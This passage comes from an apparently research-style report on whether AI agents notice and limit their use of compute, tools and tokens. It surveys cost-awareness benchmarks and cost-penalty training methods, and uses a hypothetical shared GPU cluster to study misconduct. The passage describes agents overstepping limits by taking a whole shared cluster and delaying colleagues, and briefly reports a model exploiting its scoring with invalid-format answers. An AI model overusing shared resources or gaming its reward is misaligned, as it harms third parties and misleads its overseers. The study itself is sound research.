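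Whether agents spend up to a stated cap depends on the model and its training. *EcoAgent-Bench* (2026) gave three models the same 72 questions under three budgets. Cheap evidence was enough to answer every question.

| Average spending | Budget of 90 | Budget of 240 | Budget of 480 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 34 | 62 | 90 |
| Claude Sonnet | 122 | 161 | 191 |
| Gemini | 116 | 191 | 248 |

Every model spent more on the same questions when the budget was larger. With the largest budget, Gemini bought an expensive research service on 19.4% of questions that didn't need it. But spending rose much more slowly than the budget, and no model came near the largest cap. Two models' average spending exceeded the smallest cap. The budget seems to have served as a rough guide to normal spending rather than a target or a firm limit.

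*Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, made about 14 searches per question whether its budget was 30 or 100. In *Vibe Building* (2026), by contrast, agents on a structural design task used up their allowance on 58% to 92% of answers. Those agents may have needed more attempts than they had, so using up the allowance doesn't show that they treated it as theirs to spend.

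Training agents to respect budgets could also lead them to use more when they are allowed more. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) found that models trained this way generally used more steps and tokens when the stated budget was larger, whereas models with ordinary training used fairly similar amounts across budgets. Using more is sensible if a larger budget means the user wants a more thorough job. It would be a problem on a shared cluster, where a high cap may only mean the administrator didn't want to block an occasional large experiment.

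A simulated cluster could test whether a quota weakens the norm it was meant to support. All the agents would have access to records showing that people rarely use more than 8 GPUs when others are working, and half the agents would also learn of a hard quota of 32. If those agents used more GPUs than the others, the quota would have weakened the norm. Until then, a group that sets a quota can reduce the risk by giving the reason along with the number, for example "the system stops you at 32, but please stay near 8 when others are waiting".

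## Whether agents notice what their actions cost

A stated budget or price restrains an agent only if the agent takes account of how much it uses. This ability, called cost awareness, has three parts: knowing how much an action will use, keeping track of past use, and letting both affect what to do next. An agent can have one part without the others. An agent searching for the best settings might know that each trial takes one GPU for an hour but lose count after two hundred trials. Or it might correctly report that it has used 3,000 GPU-hours and carry on exactly as it did at 30.

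An agent can be efficient, getting results with few resources, out of habit and without being aware of costs. When Bai and colleagues compared models on the same software faults, Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens than GPT-5. The models' ranking by token use was much the same on problems they all solved and on problems none of them solved, so Bai and colleagues treat token use as a trait of each model. GPT-5's lower token use therefore doesn't show that it was weighing costs. To test whether an agent weighs costs, a researcher has to change the price or the budget and see whether the agent's choices change.

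### Choosing between cheap and expensive tools

*EcoAgent-Bench* runs this kind of test. Most of its 304 tasks are questions to answer from a set of documents, and every action has a price in made-up units. A local search costs 18, reading a document 22, a broader web search 70, and a deep research service 260. In 115 tasks, only the deep research service can find the answer. In another 72, an ordinary search is enough. Ten questions rest on a false premise, so the agent should look for evidence and then decline to answer. The remaining 107 test whether the agent pays for a stronger model only when the question needs one. An agent succeeds if it looks at the evidence, answers correctly and stays within budget.

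An agent can achieve a high overall success rate without considering cost. A scripted program that always bought deep research passed 76.3% of the tasks, but only 12.2% of those in the group that rewards saving. *EcoAgent-Bench* therefore also reports the lower of two scores, one for that group and one for the remaining tasks. The table gives results for the three models that worked directly with the priced tools. Its last column divides average spending by the success rate.

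| Model | All tasks | Weaker group | Average spending | Spending per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 24.0% | 7.3% | 207 | 860 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17.4% | 6.1% | 268 | 1,540 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.9% | 3.6% | 97 | 2,490 |

GPT-5.4 spent the least per task, mainly because it gave up early or answered from memory, but it spent the most per success. Answering from memory would be the most economical choice if the answers were right, but only 25% of its answers were right on questions that an ordinary search could settle.

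Four other agents, including Claude Code with Opus 4.8, passed 54% to 65% of the tasks. They worked in folders of files under a different price list, and the benchmark didn't record which priced actions they chose, so their scores are weak evidence about cost awareness.

Varying the budget gives more direct evidence. On the 115 questions that needed deep research, the full route to an answer cost about 322 units. GPT-5.4 bought the service on none of these questions with a budget of 202, on one with a budget of 370, and on three with a budget of 644. At each budget, it called no tools in at least 64% of runs. Gemini made the opposite mistake on the easy questions, where a larger budget led it to buy research it didn't need. GPT-5.4 mostly stayed within its budget without using the budget to decide anything. These are single runs with models that newer ones have since overtaken, but an increase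 from none to three in 115 questions is too small to count as a response to the budget.

### Finding the cheapest route when prices change

*CostBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents can add up prices and plan the cheapest way to finish a task. The agents helped simulated travellers choose, for example, a hotel or a restaurant. Each task was a chain of steps, and the tool for each step had a random price between 15 and 25 units. Combined tools did several consecutive steps at once, for slightly more or less than the total price of the separate tools. If there is a combined tool for every run of two or more consecutive steps except the whole chain, a five-step task has 2⁴ − 1 = 15 possible routes and an eight-step task has 2⁷ − 1 = 127.

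Liu, Qian and colleagues tested ten models and counted how often an agent's calls exactly matched the cheapest route. Their table also includes a simple rule that always picks the tool with the lowest average cost.

| | Five steps | Eight steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.5% | 74.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.7% | 35.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 33.6% | 6.3% |
| Simple rule | 10.8% | 3.4% |

All three models still finished about nine tasks in ten at both lengths, so measuring completion alone would not have shown the difference. Models that listed more of the possible routes before starting tended to do better.

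Exact matching is a strict standard because many routes cost nearly the same. GPT-4o found the cheapest route in 13.7% of five-step tasks. But in runs without repeated or unnecessary calls, its routes cost on average only 0.23 units more than the cheapest, and a single step costs at least 15 units. Models also did better when the researchers increased the price differences. The low scores seem to reflect difficulty in comparing close totals, so an agent that fails this test might still avoid a large and obvious waste.

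The results with changing prices matter more for shared resources. When the researchers changed prices partway through some runs without announcing it, GPT-5's rate of exact matches fell by about 20 percentage points and Gemini's by almost 40. In the hardest version, GPT-5 found the cheapest route only 34.9% of the time. When the researchers withdrew a tool and told the agent, the models' scores fell less, even though the best route changed more. Liu, Qian and colleagues think this is because an agent has to notice a price change before it can replan.

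How much an agent's use of a cluster affects other people also changes without an announcement. A GPU-hour that affects nobody at 3 a.m. may delay a colleague at 9 a.m., and an agent that checked the queue only on Friday evening won't know that demand has changed.

### Deciding whether a tool is worth using

Before choosing among tools, an agent has to decide whether to use one. *To Call or Not to Call* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) divides this decision into need, utility and affordability. For a question *x*, let *s*₀(*x*) be the model's score without the tool and *s*₁(*x*) its score with it, both between 0 and 1.

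- Need: *N*(*x*) = 1 if *s*₀(*x*) is below an acceptable level, and 0 otherwise.
- Utility: Δ(*x*) = *s*₁(*x*) − *s*₀(*x*), which is negative if the tool makes the answer worse.
- Affordability: a call is worth making if its expected utility exceeds its cost. If the budget allows only *K* calls, the best policy spends them on the *K* questions with the largest positive Δ(*x*), for a total gain of Σ Δ(*x*) over those questions.

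Because no score can exceed 1, Δ(*x*) is at most 1 − *s*₀(*x*), so a tool can't improve a perfect answer, but it can make one worse. When asked about "Sky Blue" without a search tool, GPT-OSS-120B described the colour, and every claim was correct. After a web search, it wrote about Coventry City, a football club with that nickname, and the score fell to 0.58.

Wu and colleagues tested seven models on six tasks. Three tasks used factual questions and a web search tool, and three used arithmetic and a calculator. They ran each model without the tool, with the tool required, and with a free choice. They then calculated the score each model would have had if it had used the tool only where the tool helped. The table shows results for 500 requests to describe a person, place or thing. The score is the share of claims that were correct, and the percentages show how often the model searched.

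| Model | Never searching | Always searching | Own choice | Ideal choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.94 (39%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.81 (61%) |
| Gemma3-27B | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 (92%) | 0.85 (59%) |
| Mistral3.1-24B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 (0%) | 0.88 (51%) |

GPT-5.5 searched for about a third of the items and did no better than if it had never searched. Ideally, it would have searched only slightly more often, but for different items. The models also misjudged when they needed the calculator. GPT-5.5 got 99% of one set of multiplications right unaided, yet it used the calculator for 66% of them. This did no harm, because the calculator was free and accurate.

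The ideal score overstates what a better policy could achieve, because it counts only the better of two results, chosen after both are known. Suppose a model answered every question twice without any tool, and each answer had an independent 85% chance of being right. Choosing the better answer in hindsight would raise the score from 0.85 to about 0.98 by chance alone. So some of GPT-5.5's gap between 0.85 and 0.94 may be luck.

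### Keeping track of a budget

Wu and colleagues also gave models a budget of $10,000 for the whole set of questions and varied the price of a search. Before each question, they told the models the price, the total budget and the number of searches so far, and in one version also how many searches remained. Most models searched less as the price rose, but they still regularly went over budget. Qwen3-30B-A3B stayed closest to the budget.

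In the other version, the model had to work out the remaining number itself. At $100 a search, for example, a model that has made 60 searches has (10,000 − 6,000)/100 = 40 left. The calculation is easy and the prompt contained every number needed, but none of the models kept its use under control. The only models named in the results are the six open ones, which have 3 to 120 billion parameters, so a leading model of late 2026 might do better.

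When the models had a limited number of searches, they also chose poorly which questions to use them on. Part of their shortfall against the ideal policy was unavoidable, because that policy ranks all the questions together. A model that sees one question at a time has no information about whether a later one will need the search more.

To improve these choices, Wu and colleagues used the open models' internal states, the lists of numbers a model computes from a question before it produces any words. They trained a small classifier to predict from the last of these states whether the model would need help. For most models, the classifier was more accurate than the model's own statement about whether it needed help. The researchers then allowed searches only for the questions where the classifier predicted the greatest need.

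The benefits were modest and uneven. With searches allowed on 40% of the items in the table above, Gemma3-27B's score rose from 0.67 to 0.71 and Qwen3-30B-A3B's from 0.77 to 0.79, while GPT-OSS-120B's stayed at 0.72. On one set of arithmetic problems, the classifier lowered Mistral3.1-24B's score from 0.51 to 0.43. The classifier had the advantage of ranking all the questions at once. A second classifier, which predicted utility, helped even less, probably because utility depends on what the search will return.

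Shared resources would pose the same difficulty. A model's internal states may contain information about whether it can answer a question, but they can't include who is waiting for a GPU unless the agent has checked.

### Showing agents what remains

A simpler remedy is to count the agent's tool calls for it. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* introduces Budget Tracker, which does this through the prompt and needs no extra training. After every tool response, it adds a few lines showing how many calls to each tool the agent has used and how many remain, with an instruction to "make the best use of the available resources". At the start, the agent also gets brief advice on how to behave when the budget is large or small.

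The table compares agents with and without the tracker under the same cap. The web research cap applies to each of two tools separately, and the other caps apply to all calls combined.

| Task and model | Cap | Success | Calls per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web research, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 | 10.3% → 12.8% | 8.5 → 9.6 | 5.2¢ → 6.8¢ |
| Customer service, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 | 47.8% → 55.5% | 6.3 → 5.4 | 2.6¢ → 2.7¢ |
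| Customer service, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 59.0% → 63.2% | 6.6 → 6.8 | 2.9¢ → 3.0¢ |
| Coding, Gemini 3 Flash | 50 | 36.8% → 55.4% | 46.0 → 45.7 | 18.5¢ → 18.9¢ |
| Coding, Gemini 3 Flash | 70 | 63.0% → 70.0% | 53.6 → 55.1 | 21.6¢ → 23.3¢ |

The tracker improved success in every row, most of all for coding under the tighter cap. An agent that can see the cap has a chance to finish a repair before its calls run out. But the cost per task also rose in every row. The study reports a saving of 31% on web research, but it compared agents that had the tracker and a cap of 10 with agents that had no tracker and a cap of 100, so the saving came with a much smaller budget.

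Budget Tracker makes agents better at using what they have, as its designers intended. In some runs, when the agent proposed an answer, they reminded it of its unused budget and told it to keep searching. On the eight researchers' cluster, a display reading "56 GPUs free" above an instruction to make the best use of them would encourage the weekend takeover. To encourage restraint, a display would have to show something else, such as how many colleagues' jobs are waiting and for how long.

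### What stated budgets reveal about unstated limits

These studies suggest that an agent might overuse a resource because it loses count, as well as because it misses the norm, overrides it or seeks power. An agent that correctly infers that people here use about 500 GPU-hours over a weekend might try to stay within that and still exceed it because it lost track of its own use. A running total would fix this, and is much easier to provide than better judgement about norms. But losing count can't be the whole explanation, because Wu and colleagues' models often went over budget even when the prompt included the number of searches remaining.

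A poor score on *CostBench* is only weak evidence that an agent would take all 64 GPUs on a shared cluster. The cluster is probably harder in one respect, because the tests give the agent its prices, while on a cluster it has to look for how its jobs affect other people. In the phone scenarios by Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, agents often acted without looking further. But the calculation may be easier on a cluster, since an agent doesn't have to compare 127 routes to see that its jobs fill the queue and three colleagues are waiting.

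A larger gap is that the costs in these tests all come out of the user's budget. In *EcoAgent-Bench*, paging an on-call person is priced at 520 units, but the agent only has to read that price, not consider how the interruption affects the person. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates an agent's own token use from the money, time and warehouse space that its actions commit, but those resources still belong to the business the agent works for. The ComputeWise tasks of Pakhomov and colleagues measured wasted GPU time, but the GPUs were simulated and nobody else was waiting for them.

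Economists call it an externality when a decision harms people who had no part in it. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) applies the idea to shared computing, where one customer who hoards GPU memory makes the others wait. A self-interested agent could know exactly how much of its user's money it is spending and still completely ignore the delay it causes other customers.

Agents already use enough of some clusters that it matters whether they notice how much they use. On Harvard's FASRC research cluster, *Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents* (2026) found that agents made up 19.5% of the users observed but submitted 55.8% of the jobs and used 42.7% of the GPU-hours. These shares don't show whether anyone else had to wait.

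### Measuring what colleagues lose

To measure the cost to third parties, a test has to compare what happened to them with what would have happened without the agent. For waiting time, that cost is

*C* = Σ (*w* − *w*₀)

where the sum covers all the colleagues' jobs, *w* is how long a job waits with the agent on the cluster, and *w*₀ is how long it would have waited otherwise. In a simulation, researchers can find *w*₀ by running the same weekend again with the agent removed.

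GPU-hours are a poor substitute for this measure. An agent that fills the cluster all weekend uses about 4,000 GPU-hours whether its trials last twenty minutes or twelve hours, but a colleague who needs 8 GPUs may wait minutes if the trials are short and hours if they are long.

A full test could simulate the eight researchers' cluster, including the scheduler, the disk with 3 TB free, past usage records, old messages and an administrator who can receive mail. The agent would be told only to find the best settings by Monday. The simulated colleagues would submit jobs and save files on a fixed timetable. Evaluators would score the settings the agent found, and separately record the colleagues' extra waiting time, any work they lost because the disk was full, and the minutes the administrator spent dealing with the agent. Combining these into one number would hide which resource the agent had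 overused.

The test would need both a quiet weekend and a busy one, because an agent that always takes 64 GPUs would look good on the first and an agent that never takes more than 8 would look good on the second. Reporting the worse of the two results, as *EcoAgent-Bench* does with its two groups of tasks, would expose both fixed habits. In a harder version, the weekend would start quietly and colleagues would arrive unannounced on Saturday afternoon, just as prices change without warning in *CostBench*.

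The most informative comparison would vary who bears the burden of an agent's compute use. In one version, the user would pay for every GPU-hour at a price equal to the harm it does to colleagues. In the other, the user would pay nothing and colleagues would bear the same harm as delays. An agent that economizes only in the paid version can respond to charges, but either hasn't noticed the delays it causes other people or gives them little weight. To tell which, researchers could show half of the agents in the unpaid version a running total of the delay they had caused. If those agents cut back, the others had probably failed to notice. If they didn't, better information alone would not be enough to make agents economize. Logs of whether each agent checked the queue and the free disk space would help to confirm either explanation.

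Waiting times would still not show any resentment toward an agent that took the whole cluster but delayed nobody. To measure that, researchers would have to ask people who share real clusters whether the agent went too far.

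## Training agents to economize and to stop

An agent that can see what it has used still needs a reason to stop. Developers can give it one in training by scoring it on how much it uses as well as on whether it succeeds. This training should teach the agent to economize, taking a step only when the expected benefit outweighs the compute, storage and human attention the step would use, and to stop when no remaining step meets that condition.

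### When another step is worth taking

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed the standard version of this rule, notably in *Principles of metareasoning* (1991). They applied it to programs that play games such as Othello, which can always examine one more sequence of moves before choosing. The value of a computation *c* is

VOC(*c*) = E[*V*₁] − *V*₀ − cost(*c*)

Here *V*₀ is the expected value of the best choice the program could make now, and E[*V*₁] is the average value of the best choice it could make after seeing the result of *c*. The program runs the computation with the highest value, or stops computing and acts if none has a positive value.

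The rule also applies to trials on a cluster. Suppose the agent's best settings so far produce a model that is right 90% of the time. The agent thinks an untested combination has a 20% chance of reaching 92% and an 80% chance of reaching only 88%. Without a trial, it should keep its current settings. A trial gives it a 20% chance of gaining 2 points, or 0.4 points on average. If its user values each point at $100, the trial is worth $40. At $6.88 per GPU-hour, a trial that takes 4 GPU-hours costs $27.52 and is worth running, while one that takes 8 costs $55.04 and isn't. But if the 4-hour trial also delays colleagues who would pay $20 to avoid the wait, its full cost is $47.52 and the agent should skip it. The rule accounts for losses to third parties like these colleagues only if somebody includes them in the cost.

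A step that can't change the decision has no benefit. In the optimizer comparison by Pakhomov and colleagues, the agent finished runs that had already failed the task's test, even though finishing them couldn't affect its recommendation. The agent in *Agents of Chaos* that kept answering the same e-mails made this mistake too.

Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012) explain in *Selecting Computations* that an agent looking only one step ahead tends to stop too early. If one more trial couldn't overturn its current choice but two more could, it runs neither. *Learning to select computations* (2017) therefore uses a fuller definition of a computation's value, though one that is much harder to calculate. It includes the benefit of the best sequence of computations that could follow, minus a penalty for running them all.

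Hay and colleagues also proved that the best policy's average number of computations is at most the value of perfect information divided by the cost of each computation. If knowing the very best settings for certain would be worth $2,000 more than using the current ones, and each trial costs $20, the agent should run no more than 100 trials on average. An agent that submits several hundred trials on a Friday evening usually hasn't made this rough calculation. A particular case may need more trials than the average limit, because the results can stay close for a long time.

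### Why rewarding success alone leads to extra steps

Suppose training gives an agent 1 point for success and nothing for failure. Its score then doesn't depend on the resources it uses, so any step that makes success even slightly more likely is worth taking for the agent. If the 300th trial raises the chance of success by a tenth of a percentage point, the agent gains by running it, even if it occupies 8 GPUs all day. Steps that achieve nothing don't lower the score either, so training doesn't tend to remove them.

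Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CARE-PO*, looked for unnecessary tool calls in 221 runs by two sizes of Qwen3.5, a family of open models. The models were answering questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web searches and other tools. In 82.8% of the runs, a judge found at least one call that the agent could have left out or merged with another. Altogether, 68% of the calls could have been removed without breaking the chain of evidence for the answer. The rates were similar for both sizes of model, so Ye and colleagues attribute the problem more to the training objective than to the models' ability.

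The 68% overstates how often the agents chose badly, because the judge knew how each run had turned out. A search that finds nothing looks unnecessary afterwards but may have been worth trying. Repeating a search that has already returned the same page is harder to defend.

Training with tools can also teach a model to overuse them. *Learning When Not to Act* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model that was trained by reinforcement learning with tools always available and learned to use them by default, even for trivial questions.

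### Putting a price on each step

The simplest remedy is to subtract a charge for whatever the agent uses:

reward = success − λ × cost

λ (lambda) is the penalty for each unit of resource use, measured in successes. Suppose one policy succeeds 80% of the time with 20 calls, a second succeeds 76% of the time with 8 calls, and a third answers from memory and succeeds 30% of the time with no calls. The table gives their average rewards at four values of λ.

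| λ per call | 20 calls, 80% success | 8 calls, 76% success | No calls, 30% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.30 |
| 0.002 | 0.76 | 0.744 | 0.30 |
| 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| 0.06 | −0.40 | 0.28 | 0.30 |

The 20-call policy makes 12 more calls and brings 0.04 more successes, so it scores higher until the penalty per call, λ, passes 0.04/12, or about 0.0033. At that level, the penalty for 300 calls cancels out one success. A modest penalty therefore removes wasteful calls, but above about 0.058 the agent scores best by never using a tool, so it learns not to try.

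*Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues, 2024) bases a training method on Russell and Wefald's rule, which rewards a computation for improving the decision. The method scores a passage of reasoning by how much it raises the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct answer, minus a penalty for length. Raising this probability from 20% to 80% adds log 4, or about 1.39, to the score, while raising it from 90% to 95% adds only about 0.05, which is less than the penalty for a long passage. The researchers generated four passages per question, discarded those that scored below the average for that question, and trained the model on the rest.

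They compared this with training on any reasoning that reached a correct answer. Their method used 23% fewer tokens with a 3-billion-parameter model and 32% fewer with an 8-billion-parameter one, and accuracy was at least as good. These were small models from 2024 that answered science, mathematics and logic questions without tools.

### Letting training adjust the price

A developer who wants answers of about 2,000 tokens can't tell in advance which λ will produce them. Constrained training solves this by letting the developer set the target and adjusting λ along the way. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LACONIC*, do this by repeating two steps:

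1. Train the model for a step on reward − λ × cost.
2. Compare the average length *L* of its latest answers with the target *B*, and add *η*(*L*/*B* − 1) to λ, where *η* sets how fast λ changes.

With *η* = 0.1 and a target of 2,000 tokens, an average of 3,000 raises λ by 0.05, and an average of 1,600 lowers it by 0.02. If the model stays under the target long enough, λ falls to zero and training rewards only success again. *Leash* (2025) uses the same kind of adjustment.

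LACONIC penalizes only tokens above the target, because a penalty that kept rewarding shorter answers drove the model towards extremely short ones. It also caps λ so that a long correct answer always scores higher than a short wrong one. The table shows results for DeepScaleR-1.5B, a small reasoning model, averaged over four mathematics benchmarks.

| Further training | Correct answers | Tokens per answer |
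|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1% | 5,176 |
| Reward for success only | 48.4% | 3,484 |
| Fixed length penalty | 47.2% | 3,277 |
| LACONIC, target of 2,000 | 50.3% | 2,462 |

LACONIC shortened answers by 52% and lowered accuracy by 0.8 percentage points. The length penalty accounts for only part of the shortening, since training on success alone also made answers a third shorter. This is probably because training cut answers off at about 4,000 tokens, while the test allowed 32,000. Accuracy fell from 38.8% to 34.8% on the hard competition problems of AIME 2024 but barely changed on the easier MATH benchmark.

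Average targets create a more serious problem for shared resources, because a model can meet them by using very little on most tasks and far too much on a few. An agent that uses 2 GPUs on nine weekends and all 64 on the tenth averages 8.2 per weekend, but the GPUs it left free earlier don't help a researcher with a deadline on the tenth.

*Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* avoids part of this problem by scoring each run against its own stated budget. It compares eleven training objectives, using Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters that receive their total and remaining budget at every turn. In one objective, a run that goes over budget scores 0 even if it succeeds. But a failed run already scores 0, so an agent on a hopeless task loses nothing by continuing. Scoring every over-budget run at −1 makes it better to fail within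 budget than over it. Models trained this way generally kept to their budgets best, but a penalty that grew gradually with the amount over budget more often produced the most successes within budget. Developers therefore have to decide how much compliance matters compared with success.

Developers of leading products already use such training. According to the same study, Kimi K3's developers used step-shaped penalties to train a separate version of the model for each of several effort levels, then trained a single model to imitate them all.

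### Training for fewer tool calls

Difficult tasks need more calls than easy ones, so a flat charge per call falls hardest where the calls are most useful. Newer methods adjust the charge to the task. CARE-PO, the method that Ye and colleagues propose, estimates before training how many calls each task needs and keeps this reference budget fixed. The reward is

*V* × [1 + 0.5 tanh(*γ*(1 − *u*))]

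where *V* is 1 for a correct answer, and for a wrong one is a smaller amount that depends on how much of the necessary evidence the agent found. The cost *u* is the number of calls divided by the reference budget, plus the share of the evidence that is missing. Repeated calls count twice. The number *γ* sets how steeply extra calls lower the reward.

For a task with a reference budget of 4 calls, *γ* = 1 and all the evidence found, a correct answer scores 1.23 after 2 calls, 1.00 after 4 and 0.62 after 8. Because tanh levels off, a correct answer always scores at least 0.5 and a wrong one always scores less. An agent therefore can't raise its score by giving up a correct answer to save calls.

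During training, a tag in the prompt set the penalty for calls, so that users could later choose between low-effort and high-effort settings of the same model. The table compares both settings on GAIA with the original models and OTC-PO, a 2025 method that scores each attempt against the shortest correct attempt at the same task.

| Qwen3.5 model | Original | OTC-PO | CARE-PO, low effort | CARE-PO, high effort |
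|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B: success | 27.5% | 28.1% | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| 4B: calls | 8.3 | 4.1 | 5.0 | 7.6 |
| 9B: success | 40.2% | 40.6% | 39.8% | 43.8% |
| 9B: calls | 8.3 | 5.0 | 3.4 | 4.4 |
| 27B: success | 51.3% | 52.1% | 57.4% | 54.7% |
| 27B: calls | 10.7 | 5.6 | 5.2 | 6.1 |

Most of these savings seem to come from cutting wasted calls. In the 9B model, more than half of the reduction at the low-effort setting came from runs that had previously used all 20 allowed calls, and nearly all of those runs had ended in wrong answers. Stating a call budget in the original 9B model's prompt worked much worse. Success fell to 35.4%, and the number of calls rose slightly.

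But the judge classed 21% of the removed calls as necessary, and performance fell on simpler tests. Most questions in 2WikiMultihopQA require combining two facts, so few calls can be removed without losing needed information. The 9B model's success rate on that benchmark fell from 75.8% to 63.2% at low effort and to 70.4% at high effort. The 27B model had no significant loss on any of the four additional benchmarks.

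The evidence on OTC-PO is mixed. *Toward Efficient Agents* (2026), a survey, says it reduces redundant calls without sacrificing correct answers. It did so on GAIA, but on 2WikiMultihopQA it lowered the 4B model's success rate from 66.0% to 52.0%, and *AdaTIR* (2026) also reports lower accuracy with it. Both negative results come from studies that reimplemented OTC-PO and were promoting a rival method, so they may understate its performance.

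Chen and colleagues penalize extra tool calls less on questions the model still finds hard. For each question, they generate 16 attempts, at least two of them without tools. If *d* is the share of attempts that fail, a correct attempt keeps a fraction *d* + (1 − *d*)*ε* of its reward, where *ε* falls as the attempt makes more calls than the correct attempt with the fewest. If *ε* is 0.5, for example, a correct attempt keeps 56% of its reward when 14 of the 16 attempts succeed, and 94% when only 2 succeed.

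This method reduced calls by 18% to 25% in three small models compared with training on success alone, while average performance rose. The researchers also gave some tokens more weight in training, which may explain part of the improvement. The savings came mainly from questions that needed a search. On mathematics, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model went from 0.96 calls per problem to 0.99.

### Recognising a hopeless task

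An agent can economize on every individual step and still waste a weekend on a task it can't finish. To stop in time, it has to estimate its chances as it goes. In BAGEN, their study of budget awareness, Lin and colleagues tested this on Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 Instant, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-235B in four environments:

- Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes to targets, with 2,500 tokens per puzzle.
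- Search-R1, which requires several linked searches, with 3,500 tokens per question.
- SWE-bench, with up to 160 turns per software repair.
- Warehouse, a business simulation with limits on money, time and storage space.

The researchers first recorded everything each model did while working without a budget limit. They then replayed the record up to each turn and asked the same model how much more it would need. The model could give a range or answer "impossible". This method measures the ability to estimate separately from the ability to do the task, and leaves the resources used for estimating out of the measurements.

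A range earned credit only if it contained the true amount, and wider ranges earned less. If an agent had 1,000 tokens still to use, a forecast of 800 to 1,200 scored 1 − 400/1,000 = 0.6, while a forecast of 500 to 900 scored nothing.

Models' performance on a task correlated only weakly, at about 0.35, with how well they estimated what it would require. On Search-R1, Opus answered the most questions correctly (75.8%), but its estimated ranges contained the true amount only 23.1% of the time, compared with 36.5% for Sonnet. In all 20 combinations of model and environment, models underestimated their needs more often than they overestimated them. Weaker models were generally more optimistic.

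The models also recognised failure late. In runs that eventually failed, they still called the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. That rate dropped sharply only in the last fifth of the run.

Even so, Lin and colleagues calculated that acting on the warnings, by stopping each run the first time the model answered "impossible", would have saved a lot.

| Model | Tokens saved on failed runs | Failed runs stopped | False alarms |
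|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 64.1% | 124 of 215 | 6.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.7% | 123 of 221 | 2.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.6% | 101 of 183 | 3.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 38.8% | 140 of 306 | 4.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28.2% | 62 of 169 | 2.2% |

A false alarm is an answer of "impossible" during a run that later succeeded. Stopping runs at these false alarms would have lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

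Savings can be this large despite such late recognition because one warning is enough to end a run. An agent that usually answers "feasible" but has a 20% chance of answering "impossible" at each of five independent checks will answer "impossible" at least once in 67% of runs.

Whether early stopping is worthwhile depends on what else the user could do with the tokens. Suppose each of 100 tasks uses a million tokens, 30 fail, and early stopping saves half the tokens on failed runs but loses 3 successes. The 15 million tokens saved would be enough for 15 more tasks, about 10 of which should succeed. A user with a queue of similar tasks would therefore complete more of them, but a user with one important task may prefer to let the agent continue. This calculation leaves out the tokens used to ask the agent for an estimate at every turn.

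Lin and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B to make these estimates on Sokoban. Supervised fine-tuning on examples raised its accuracy at judging whether a task was feasible from 25.5% to about 90%, which suggests that the model largely had this ability already. It had more trouble estimating ranges, 10.5% of which contained the true amount before training and 47% after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Teaching the model to give very wide ranges raised this above 90%, but ranges that wide are of little use for planning.

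Reinforcement learning without the examples failed completely. The model either called every task impossible or exploited the scoring with answers in an invalid format. Models trained on one environment kept only 17% to 36% of their reward in another. On SWE-bench, the environment closest to an agent's everyday work, the trained model judged feasibility correctly only 28.9% of the time and produced no accurate ranges.

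### Spending a fixed budget better without training

A program around the model can do some of this work instead. In *Spend Less, Reason Better*, Li, Deng and colleagues (2026) let an agent develop several lines of investigation as branches of a tree. After each step, the same model scores how much progress the step made. The agent continues along the same branch if the step was useful and tries a different approach if it achieved nothing.

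The program picks the next branch to develop at random, but it explores widely at first and increasingly favors higher-valued branches as the budget runs down. Each branch's weight is its value *V* raised to the power 1/*r*, where *r* is the fraction of the budget that remains. Suppose one branch has a value of 0.8 and another 0.4. With the full budget left, the better branch has a 0.8/1.2, or 67%, chance of being picked. With a quarter left, the weights are 0.8⁴ and 0.4⁴, and its chance rises to 94%.

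The researchers compared this method with running complete attempts side by side and taking a majority vote. Across four sets of questions that required several searches, GPT-OSS-20B gave exactly the right answer 33.8% of the time using the method with 5 tool calls, and 33.4% of the time using voting with 20. At 10 calls, voting scored 26.8% and a tree with randomly chosen branches scored 21.5%. Choosing branches by the critic's scores raised the tree's result to 30.9%, and also adjusting the choices to the remaining budget raised it to 38.8%.

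Like Budget Tracker, the method uses its budget well but doesn't try to save any of it. It normally keeps exploring until the budget runs out, even after it has found an answer. Utility-Guided Agent Orchestration, which *Toward Efficient Agents* describes, is closer to Russell and Wefald's rule because it compares stopping with other actions by estimated gain and cost.

### What a cost penalty can teach by mistake

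An agent that has learned to make fewer calls may skip checks that protect other people. Suppose the penalty λ is 0.0033 per call, and the agent could use three calls to look at the queue, the free disk space and the group's old messages. Those calls would lower its score by about 0.01. Unless they raise its chance of success by at least a percentage point, training will discourage them, because colleagues' lost work doesn't affect the score. But an agent would discover unstated limits through these same calls, so a penalty meant to reduce overuse could make it less likely to find those limits. Developers could avoid this by not penalizing such checks during training, or by including in the score the harm the checks prevent.

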